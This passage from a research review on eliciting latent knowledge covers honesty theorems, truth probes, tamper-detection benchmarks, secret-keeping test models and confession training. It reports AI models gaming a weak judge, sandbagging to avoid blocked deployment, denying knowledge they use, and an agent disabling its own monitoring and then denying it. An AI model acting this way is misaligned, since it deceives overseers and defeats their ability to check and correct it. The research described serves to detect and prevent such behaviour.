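Theorem 4.1 makes rewarding true answers look promising. Even a less capable agent does best under such a reward by giving its most probable answer, as a referee would if an infallible video review checked every call. Economists have designed other arrangements that reward honesty. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this incentive depends on the seller handing over the object every time. ELK requires an agent that remains honest after training, when nobody checks or rewards its answers, so the goal it has learned matters.

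### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the evaluator's verdict, which is its best guess about Y given the evidence available to it. The agent receives 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. The evaluation simulator is the agent that always predicts the verdict.

Theorem 5.1 is the result that learnable mistakes during training make every robustly capable agent an evaluation simulator, and so dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given the agent's observations o, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

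argmax P\*(E = y | o) ≠ argmax P\*(Y = y | o),

where "argmax" means the value of y with the highest probability.

Not every evaluator bias meets this definition. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and overlooks a certain kind of bug 30 per cent of the time. An agent that recognises the bug should still report it, because the report will match the label in 70 per cent of cases. If the engineer overlooks the bug 60 per cent of the time, the agent scores better by calling the code correct.

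In the proof, the reward depends on matching the verdict, so an optimal policy predicts the verdict. A sufficiently capable agent also has an accurate model of the environment, so it knows the code is faulty. When it answers "correct", it says something it does not believe.

Capability here means the agent's ability to earn the training reward. An agent that reported the bug anyway would be more honest, but it would not be robustly capable by this definition. Real training does not always produce an agent that is robustly capable in this sense. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from labels produced by a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, although it was rewarded for fitting the weaker model's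 labels. One proposed explanation is that training stops before the student has learned all its teacher's errors. This is compatible with Theorem 5.1, because such a student does not yet predict the labels optimally. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points out that students in these experiments avoid only some of the errors, and gives sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, as an example of an error that tends to persist.

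### When the feedback is perfect

The impossibility theorem, Theorem 5.2, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under at least one other set of conditions. It proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may, under this assumption, produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The theorem applies an older idea, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learns to reach a coin which is always in the same place. When someone moves the coin, the agent may competently go to the wrong position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the designers specify the right goal,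 and gave examples from several kinds of deep learning system.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. An engineer supplies the labels, all of which are right. The agent later receives adversarial code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. For example, a search program might work on every list the engineer would try but fail on lists of more than a billion entries, because it adds two positions and gets a number too large to store in the space provided.

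The proof compares two goals, U and Ũ. An answer scores 1 under U if it is the one most likely to be true given what the agent observes, and 1 under Ũ if it matches the engineer's verdict. The engineer is always right about the training code, so the same policies are optimal for both goals in training, and no amount of training data can distinguish the two goals.

An agent that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions is also optimal for U on the training code, so it is one of the robustly capable agents that the strategy may produce. Given the faulty search program, it answers "correct", because the engineer would. That answer scores 1 under Ũ and 0 under U. An honest agent answers "faulty" and gets the opposite scores. Both agents got full marks in training, so a strategy that is indifferent between them may produce either one.

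Even if the developers learned about this fault and added it to the training set, the same proof would work with any other fault that the engineer cannot see, because it requires only one set of conditions in which the evaluator goes wrong. The theorem therefore supports ARC's conclusion that better data alone probably cannot solve ELK.

### Strategies that may escape

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either. Once indifference is assumed, the only step left is to prove that an evaluation simulator is among the agents that do perfectly in training, which ARC had already argued informally. The formal version adds exact conditions, which make it easier to see which strategies might avoid the result.

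According to the abstract, the theorem covers feedback-based strategies that depend "only on agent behaviour". Indifference is a slightly different condition, because developers can use gradient descent to score networks on their answers alone, and the training will still have an inductive bias. If developers could prove that this bias favours honest agents, their strategy would no longer be indifferent. Nobody has such a proof, so for now the two descriptions cover much the same strategies in practice.

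ARC's penalties are not indifferent either, because they give different scores to two reporters whose answers are identical. Theorem 5.2 therefore does not rule them out, and the case against them still depends on ARC's counterexamples. For the same reason, the theorem may not rule out a method that examines the model's activations.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* tries to create a helpful bias through the form of the training data. It records most text as a claim that someone made, such as "A wrote X", and treats "X is true" as a separate, hidden statement that may explain why A wrote it. A user can then ask whether X is true rather than what people would say about it. The design assumes that facts explain text better than habits of speech do, since one fact can account for what many people write. Its proponents present this as a premise that needs empirical support.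 If the premise is correct, training would favour the honest answer, but the theorem is not evidence for or against it.

Another response is to accept an indifferent strategy and test the agents it produces. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related limit on testing. If an agent can detect signs that it is being evaluated, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a group of agents that behave alike in those tests. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Testing for honesty is difficult even when an agent can't detect evaluation, because developers can mark only the answers they can check.

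*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, given its past behaviour and assuming that a world model guides it. Friedl and colleagues note that these bounds cover only mistaken goals that stay statistically correlated with the intended one. An engineer's verdicts on adversarial code may not be correlated with the truth.

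### How likely the failure is

Theorem 5.2 proves that an indifferent strategy can produce an evaluation simulator, but it doesn't give the probability of that outcome. Training could find the simulator nearly always or almost never.

There is some evidence that training can favour the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews findings that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and suggests that if a model already understands the relevant concept well, the truth may be simpler for it to learn than the evaluator's misunderstandings. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, giving the stronger model extra training on unlabelled data related to the task made it better at recovering the truth from weak labels.

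Research on whether models trained on easy examples can handle hard ones is less clear. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reviews some studies in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, and others in which hard data worked better. These studies also measure something slightly different from what the theorem covers. A model may fail on hard code because it lacks the ability to find the fault, or because it has learned to predict what an engineer who cannot find the fault would say. The theorem covers only the second kind of failure.

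### Shared concepts and a single answer

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. This rules out ontology mismatch, which ARC considered the hardest part of the problem. The impossibility result is no less worrying under this assumption, since it means that honesty can fail even when the agent and the developers share the same concepts. The assumption matters more for the positive result in Theorem 4.1, because if a question refers to nothing in the agent's model, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

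The agent also makes only one decision, its answer. In Theorems 4.1 and 5.1, that answer cannot change anything else that affects the score, so the theorems do not cover an agent that persuades the evaluator to reach a different verdict. Friedl and colleagues mention a partial extension of the underlying result to decisions with such effects.

Finally, the evaluator is assumed to have a correct model of the world and to make mistakes only because it lacks information. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic. To model an evaluator with mistaken beliefs, they would use the diagrams that Foxabbott and colleagues developed, which could also represent more than two agents.

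## Can knowledge be read from a model's internal activations?

The impossibility theorem may not apply to methods that look inside the network, where the SmartVault's predictor must represent the theft. Since 2022, researchers have searched for similar hidden facts in real language models. They can often recover a fact that the model's output contradicts, but nearly all their tests use facts they already knew.

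### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from that list. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the text x, θ is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5.

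To train a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements that people know to be true or false, runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer. A fitting procedure then adjusts θ and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The model doesn't change. In a made-up example with only two activations, "Paris is in France" produces (2, 1) and "Paris is in Spain" produces (−1, 1). With weights θ = (1, 0) and a constant b = 0, the totals are 2 and −1, so p is 0.88 for the true statement and 0.27 for the false one. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that were not used to fit it.

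A probe's label can be any property of the text. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a model's reply is a lie, with a separate probe for each of four models. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The audit also tests each probe on kinds of lie absent from its training data, because a probe may have learned to detect only one kind.

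ARC's original problem applies here too, because a probe trained on statements that people can check could learn to read either the truth or what a well-informed person would believe.

### Searching without labels

One way around this is to use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then looks for the linear probe with the lowest loss over n pairs:

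L = (1/n) Σ { [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]² }

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that always gives 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss does not settle which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

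CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Prompts full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80 per cent.

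*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "k", so a low loss does not show that the probe has found knowledge. If the feature is h, the probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.

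The theorem leaves open whether a linear probe can express such a feature and whether training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They took film reviews, which CCS normally sorts well into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In another, Alice answered sample questions correctly except those about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer Alice would give about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

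Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for the experiment with Alice's stated opinion. The probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. Under either explanation, the probe has found something other than knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with a method that ignores logic and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The two methods made similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributes little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the texts. That step relies on the unproven assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

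Burns has argued that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. A direction in the activations that represents one of these sets would be a form of the human simulator, and adding more rules of logic to the loss would not remove it.

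### Models trained to err on cue

To test a probe properly, researchers need a model that has the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task. Their "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". For 23 + 45, the model accepts 68 when the name is Alice and 78 when it is Bob, because Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. The study used 96 quirky models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve datasets.

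In the most demanding test, the researchers trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour the probe recovered:

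share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was 0.53, the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling was 0.87, the score of one trained on the correct labels in Alice's contexts. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89 per cent.

Probes on middle layers tended to give the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's upcoming output instead. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap in the hard test, but only 15 per cent when it was trained on all the questions at once, even though being able to train on all of them was supposed to be the advantage of a method that needs no labels.

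Bob's arithmetic is a fairly easy case, because the model needs the true sum to work out the wrong one. A reading task is more revealing. When asked whether one sentence contradicts another, Bob only looks for negation words such as "not" and "never". The model could follow this rule without working out whether the sentences conflict, yet the best probe recovered 86 per cent of the gap. Apparently the model still did the original computation after fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning was light, and when Mallen and colleagues retrained all of a model's weights, the best method's recovery in the hard test fell from 76 to 69 per cent. A model that had learned from the start to simulate its evaluator might not compute a separate true answer when it doesn't need one.

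### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used four text datasets to recreate the SmartVault, where people can at least see what the sensors show. One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a vault holds an object called "Diamond". Some lines of code protect the diamond and others try to steal it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include a diamond. The code might replace the diamond with a rock of the same hardness and force the other two measurements to come out right, so that all three indicate the diamond is still there.

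The training data has 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted programs are fakes with three good readings, but the labels don't identify them. A detector has to separate the fakes from the programs in which the diamond really is safe.

Clumsy tampering may fool only some of the sensors, so conflicting measurements can be a clue. One technique trains a probe to treat these cases as tampering, on the assumption that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. It did best on a dataset of stories in which an AI may fake its profits, but fell far short of the nearly perfect score of a detector trained on the true labels. Training only on trusted stories sometimes produced a detector that ranked fakes above honest successes. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper's text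 and its summary of results are inconsistent about how close they came to the detector trained on true labels. None of the more elaborate techniques helped much on a fourth dataset, where the task was to spot faulty code that passes its tests.

A technique that learns from failed tampering attempts works only to the extent that they resemble successful ones. Roger and colleagues point out that two of their datasets contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence behind. Similarly, the tampering in ARC's worst case has no recognisable similarity to anything people can catch.

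### Looking for anomalies

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model is producing its answer in the usual way, without trying to read what the model knows. It treats an unusual computation as a reason to distrust the answer. A detector needs a set of trusted cases but no examples of failure.

Mallen and colleagues built a simple version for their quirky models. For each question they collected a probe's output at every layer into one list, z. They computed the average list μ for Alice's easy questions and a table Σ of how the entries vary together, and scored each new question by its distance from the average:

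d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

With a single entry, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many more features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues consider the technique unready for high-stakes use. It also has a problem in principle, because a computation can be unusual for innocent reasons, such as a question harder than any in the trusted set.

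Christiano proposed this idea in 2022 as an approach to ELK, and ARC's version is more ambitious than measuring a distance. ARC would first find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond in ordinary cases, then flag any case where the same forecast arises for a different reason, such as a photograph over the lens. This requires a precise definition of an explanation and a practical way to find one, and ARC is still working on both. Christiano's 2026 assessment implies that ARC has no working detector yet, and the published experiments test statistical substitutes for one.

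### Models that keep a secret

Quirky models give wrong answers, but a model may also use a fact while denying that it knows it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to do this. The first gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The same group had tried this idea on a smaller scale in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). The second follows an encoded instruction hidden in its prompt. The third has inferred the user's sex from the pattern of its training examples, and gives advice that fits that sex but denies knowing it when asked.

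A second, smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret using various techniques. Three of these read the activations, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there, and a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both made the auditor more successful. But the most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which requires no access to its internals. The training seems to have taught these models to refuse to answer questions about the secret without making it hard to extract.

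Activation Oracles are a more general tool. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, and in practice it is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and, at an early layer, add the other model's activations v to the oracle's own activations h at that position:

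h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added part the same size as h. In its roughly one million training examples, the oracle answers questions about a model's hidden instructions, answers yes/no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after a passage. None of these examples comes from a model with a secret.

Even so, the oracle found some of the secrets. It named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations, and identified the encoded instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. On two of the three kinds of model, it matched or beat the best method without internal access. But an overseer who relied on it for the secret word would still be wrong about four times in five. Its answers also come with no warning that they may be wrong, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train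 it to express uncertainty and it often answers when its confidence is low.

Activation oracles are the closest anyone has come to building ARC's reporter for a general-purpose language model, and they share the reporter's weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers as any reader of that text would, much as a human simulator does with the video. The secret-word test is informative because the word does not appear in the text for a reader to find. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to do the reporting.

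### What MechELK measures

The highest recent figures come from Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, a procedure with three stages. The first picks the layer where swapping in the activations from a prompt that includes the correct answer does most to raise the probability of that answer. From that layer it takes the features that differ most between prompts with the correct answer and prompts with a wrong one. The second tests whether each feature affects the output, by moving the activations h a small distance ε along the feature's direction v and back:

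score = [P(y\* | h + εv) − P(y\* | h − εv)] / 2ε

where y\* is the correct answer. With ε = 0.1, a feature that moves the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.34 scores 0.2, which passes the threshold of 0.15. The last stage strengthens the features that passed and lets the model answer again.

Park and colleagues report that MechELK finds latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of the cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive. This detection rate appears in the abstract without a breakdown. They separately report an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent for the answers MechELK produces, compared with 78.5 per cent for CCS. These averages don't match the paper's main results, which work out at 83.4 per cent for MechELK and 74.0 per cent for CCS.

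A more serious problem is that MechELK needs the correct answer as an input. It selects features because they make y\* more likely, so strengthening them predictably makes the model output y\*. Given a wrong answer instead, the same steps might well find features that make that answer more likely, which would be an obvious thing to test. An owner who doesn't know whether the diamond is in the vault could not use MechELK to find out. It is better suited to studying where a model stores facts that people already know.

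### When does a readable feature count as a belief?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but this does not establish that the model believes it. On any set of statements that people can check, many properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a feature as belief-like, each a matter of degree.

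- Accuracy: the feature is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. In earlier work they had tested some probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.
- Coherence: a sentence and its negation get opposite values, and rewording a sentence doesn't change its value. CCS depends on this criterion alone, and too many other features satisfy it.
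- Uniformity: the same way of reading the feature works for cities, numbers and people. The evidence here is slightly unfavourable, as Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.
- Use: the model relies on the feature to decide what to output. A researcher can test this by changing the feature. If pushing "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" leads the model to recommend a newspaper in the rain, the model was using it.

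On ARC's informal account, a model knows a fact when one of its features tracks the fact and the tracking helps the model do its task. This is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy and use. They add uniformity largely for practical reasons, since without it nobody could apply a probe trained on subjects they can check to subjects they can't. Their criteria also make it doubtful that the model knows the right answer in Bob's reading task, because it seems to represent that answer without using it.

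Some philosophers and computer scientists reject the whole project because, they argue, a language model only predicts the next word and so cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people track the truth at least some of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no feature that meets the criteria, and that talk of belief would then not be very useful.

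Many experimenters reply to the objection by setting a more modest goal. For Farquhar and colleagues, it is enough that something in the model's weights leads to consistently successful predictions, whether or not it counts as belief. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than human judges, as long as it makes different mistakes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, call a modest version of this the "weak hope", in which a lie detector is one auditing tool among several and need only detect something correlated with lying. Their "strong hope" is to conclude with, say, 95 per cent confidence that a model does not believe it has some dangerous goal. The experimenters' reply is enough for the weak hope but not for the strong one, because a probe that detects only a correlate of belief could miss a model that does believe it has such a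 goal.

### From planted knowledge to knowledge nobody can check

The planted secrets give researchers a known answer to score against, but the models may not know their secrets in the intended sense. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial, or may have learned to give it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. They therefore trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One of these models writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman, uses feminine word endings when translating her sentence into French, and then tells her that it has no information about her gender.

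They tried four detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. Two were activation probes, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was another model that read the written reasoning. For the three that didn't read the reasoning, median accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on instructed lies and between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained lies, where 0.5 is guessing. The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They also corrected an error in an influential earlier probe study, which reduced the share of lies caught, with one false alarm per hundred honest replies, from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

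Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this kind of test. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which already requires some kind of lie detector. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect.

Knowledge that no human can check differs from a planted secret in other ways too. A secret word, a user's sex and a sum are all human concepts, so the tests avoid ontology mismatch. The researchers also knew the answers to Mallen and colleagues' "hard" questions. Known answers help researchers choose a method. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question to the oracle and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts, a comparison that an overseer facing an unknown fact could not make. In most of these experiments, the models were not trained to evade the detector. *A Lie Detector Test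 for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade its method of reading hidden knowledge, and recommends using the method only alongside other checks.

Tests with planted secrets are therefore better at showing that a method fails than that it works. A probe that misses a secret researchers fully understand is unlikely to do better on one that nobody understands. A probe that finds the planted secret has passed an easy test, and the case for trusting it further depends on how well it carries over from one kind of question or lie to another. The results from quirky models give some reason to expect that probes can carry over from easy questions to hard ones, but the drop in performance from instructed lies to trained ones is a bad sign. Researchers could get somewhat closer to the real problem by probing models on questions that nobody can answer yet and scoring the probes once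 the answers are known. That would still not test probes on facts that people never learn, such as a theft that no one discovers.

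## Can a model be trained to say what it knows?

Developers can train a model to report on itself in ordinary sentences instead of fitting a probe. These reports can describe a hidden goal that nobody built a probe to find, but they may be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that weakened its own monitoring and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

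OpenAI knew the denial was false, so it must have had another way to find out what the agent had done. ELK is about reports that nobody can check like this. Several groups have trained models to report more honestly. For each method, it matters whether the model bases its reports on what it knows or on a prediction of what the grader will accept.

### Admitting mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each of 385 school-level questions. In one, the model answers correctly and, when the user asks whether its answer was true, says yes. In the other, it gives a wrong answer and then admits that it was false, so the training also teaches the model to make mistakes.

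The tests were much longer tasks in which the model's instructions contained a hidden goal and told the model to keep it confidential. For example, a model booking flights for conference visitors had to use American Airlines even though other flights were far cheaper. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal and scored its answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

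where precision is the share of its admissions that are correct and recall is the share of hidden goals it admits to. A model that admits to 97 hidden goals out of 100 and makes one false admission scores about 0.98, which was the trained model's average. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden goal and scored 0. The trained model also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the goal's details, depending on the task.

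Li and colleagues also tested honesty separately from truthfulness. They collected very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. A model that calls its usual answer to such a question false is truthful but not honest, because it believes the answer. Most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared when the researchers trained the model to say what was true, but much of it returned when they trained the model to say what it believed. Developers who want to train honesty therefore need to know what the model believes, not just what is true. Li and colleagues could learn this by asking the same question repeatedly, but that works only if the model isn't hiding its answer.

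The hidden goals were also written in the model's instructions, where an overseer could have read them, so they were not latent knowledge in ARC's sense. The test measured the model's willingness to disclose a text rather than its ability to report something found only in its activations. The model may have confessed partly because training made it less obedient to its developer, who had instructed it to keep the goal secret. After training, it followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. They also warn that a goal acquired during training might work differently from one in a prompt, and that a model may pursue such a goal without being able to put it into words.

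In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag their own covert misbehaviour as it happens, without being asked.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's confession training rewards the model for honesty instead of giving it examples to copy. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that after the model answers a user, a system message asks it to list the requirements its answer should have met, assess whether it met each one, and mention any doubts or judgement calls. A judge model scores this report for honesty alone. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it got by cheating and can earn a second reward by admitting it. The judge doesn't need to know the correct answer to the task, so OpenAI can add confessions to all its ordinary training tasks.

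The judge can be fooled, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the cheat, and if this convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting it earns more reward on average than lying.

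One test of the idea used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which was bad at counting, became worse at spotting violations as training went on. The accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100 per cent over the same period.

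In other tests, where the model had misbehaved in a specific way, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed a requirement and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), where the trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so because a high score would have stopped its deployment.

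A model that shifts from "unsure" to a definite admission may have become more thorough rather than more honest. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tests in which the model lies in its confessions before training, as GPT-4.1 lied about its hidden goals.

When Barak, Wu and colleagues posted the same essay on a discussion forum, a reader objected that it did not address the ELK problem. The reader argued that a model might confess as a human simulator would, admitting only to wrongdoing that people would notice. If the model confessed that "this is fine", checking the confession would be as hard as checking the original answer. Barak and colleagues replied that a model can seldom be certain what the judge will miss, so confessing is the safer choice.

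Suppose the judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing some subtle tampering, but a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. If both outcomes carry the same penalty, the model's average penalty is 50 times higher for confessing than for keeping quiet. It would do better to admit some trivial fault instead. Barak and colleagues said they were giving the judge more computation and heavily penalising any confession that leaves out tampering. With these numbers, the penalty for an omission would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for an inaccuracy. If the judge never notices the tampering, no penalty is large enough, because it is never applied. Confession training could then still select an evaluation simulator. The word-count experiment doesn't test this case, since anyone can count words once the confession points to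 the right sentence.

Fine-tuning the judge to detect lies may not help much. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models fine-tuned this way did poorly on new kinds of lie, where larger models that were only prompted often beat them. A model can also conceal a great deal without saying anything false. Barak and colleagues concede that a model may confess honestly to everything developers ask about but not to things they didn't know to ask about.

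### Answering for an ideal evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (ECT) leaves flawed feedback uncorrected and adds to each training prompt a description of the evaluator who will reward the answer, including the evaluator's faults. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. The hope is that the model has learned how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator and can extend the pattern to one that did not appear in training.

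In one of its two small experiments, Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model got a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. Agreeing with a wrong answer therefore earned more than correcting it only when s was above 1. The training prompts stated values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, and the test prompts stated a value of zero. In the test, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained on the same rewards without being told s. Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. In six of the nine runs the model learned to follow the stated value of s, while in the other three it went on agreeing with the user.

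The other experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted writing labelled by slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When prompted for "UNBIASED" writing, a label that never occurred in training, the model gave even-handed responses 64.8 per cent of the time. Training without labels gave 49.8 per cent, and training with shuffled labels gave 49.4 per cent. The original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

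ECT deliberately trains a model much like an evaluation simulator, then asks it to simulate an evaluator who makes no mistakes. If the model uses its own beliefs as that evaluator's verdicts, its answers will be honest. But it might instead give the verdicts of an unusually careful person. Every evaluator in the training data is fallible, so the data could fit both interpretations equally well, and Theorem 5.2 shows why such a tie is dangerous.

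Neither experiment can show which interpretation a model would adopt, because neither involves a fact hidden from the overseer; anyone can check a one-digit sum, for example. The arithmetic training also rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers whenever s was below 1, so responding to a label of zero meant doing more of something it had already practised. A closer test would train the model with evaluators who each lack some of the evidence, then ask it about facts that none of them could have seen.

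### Reports that an outsider could not write

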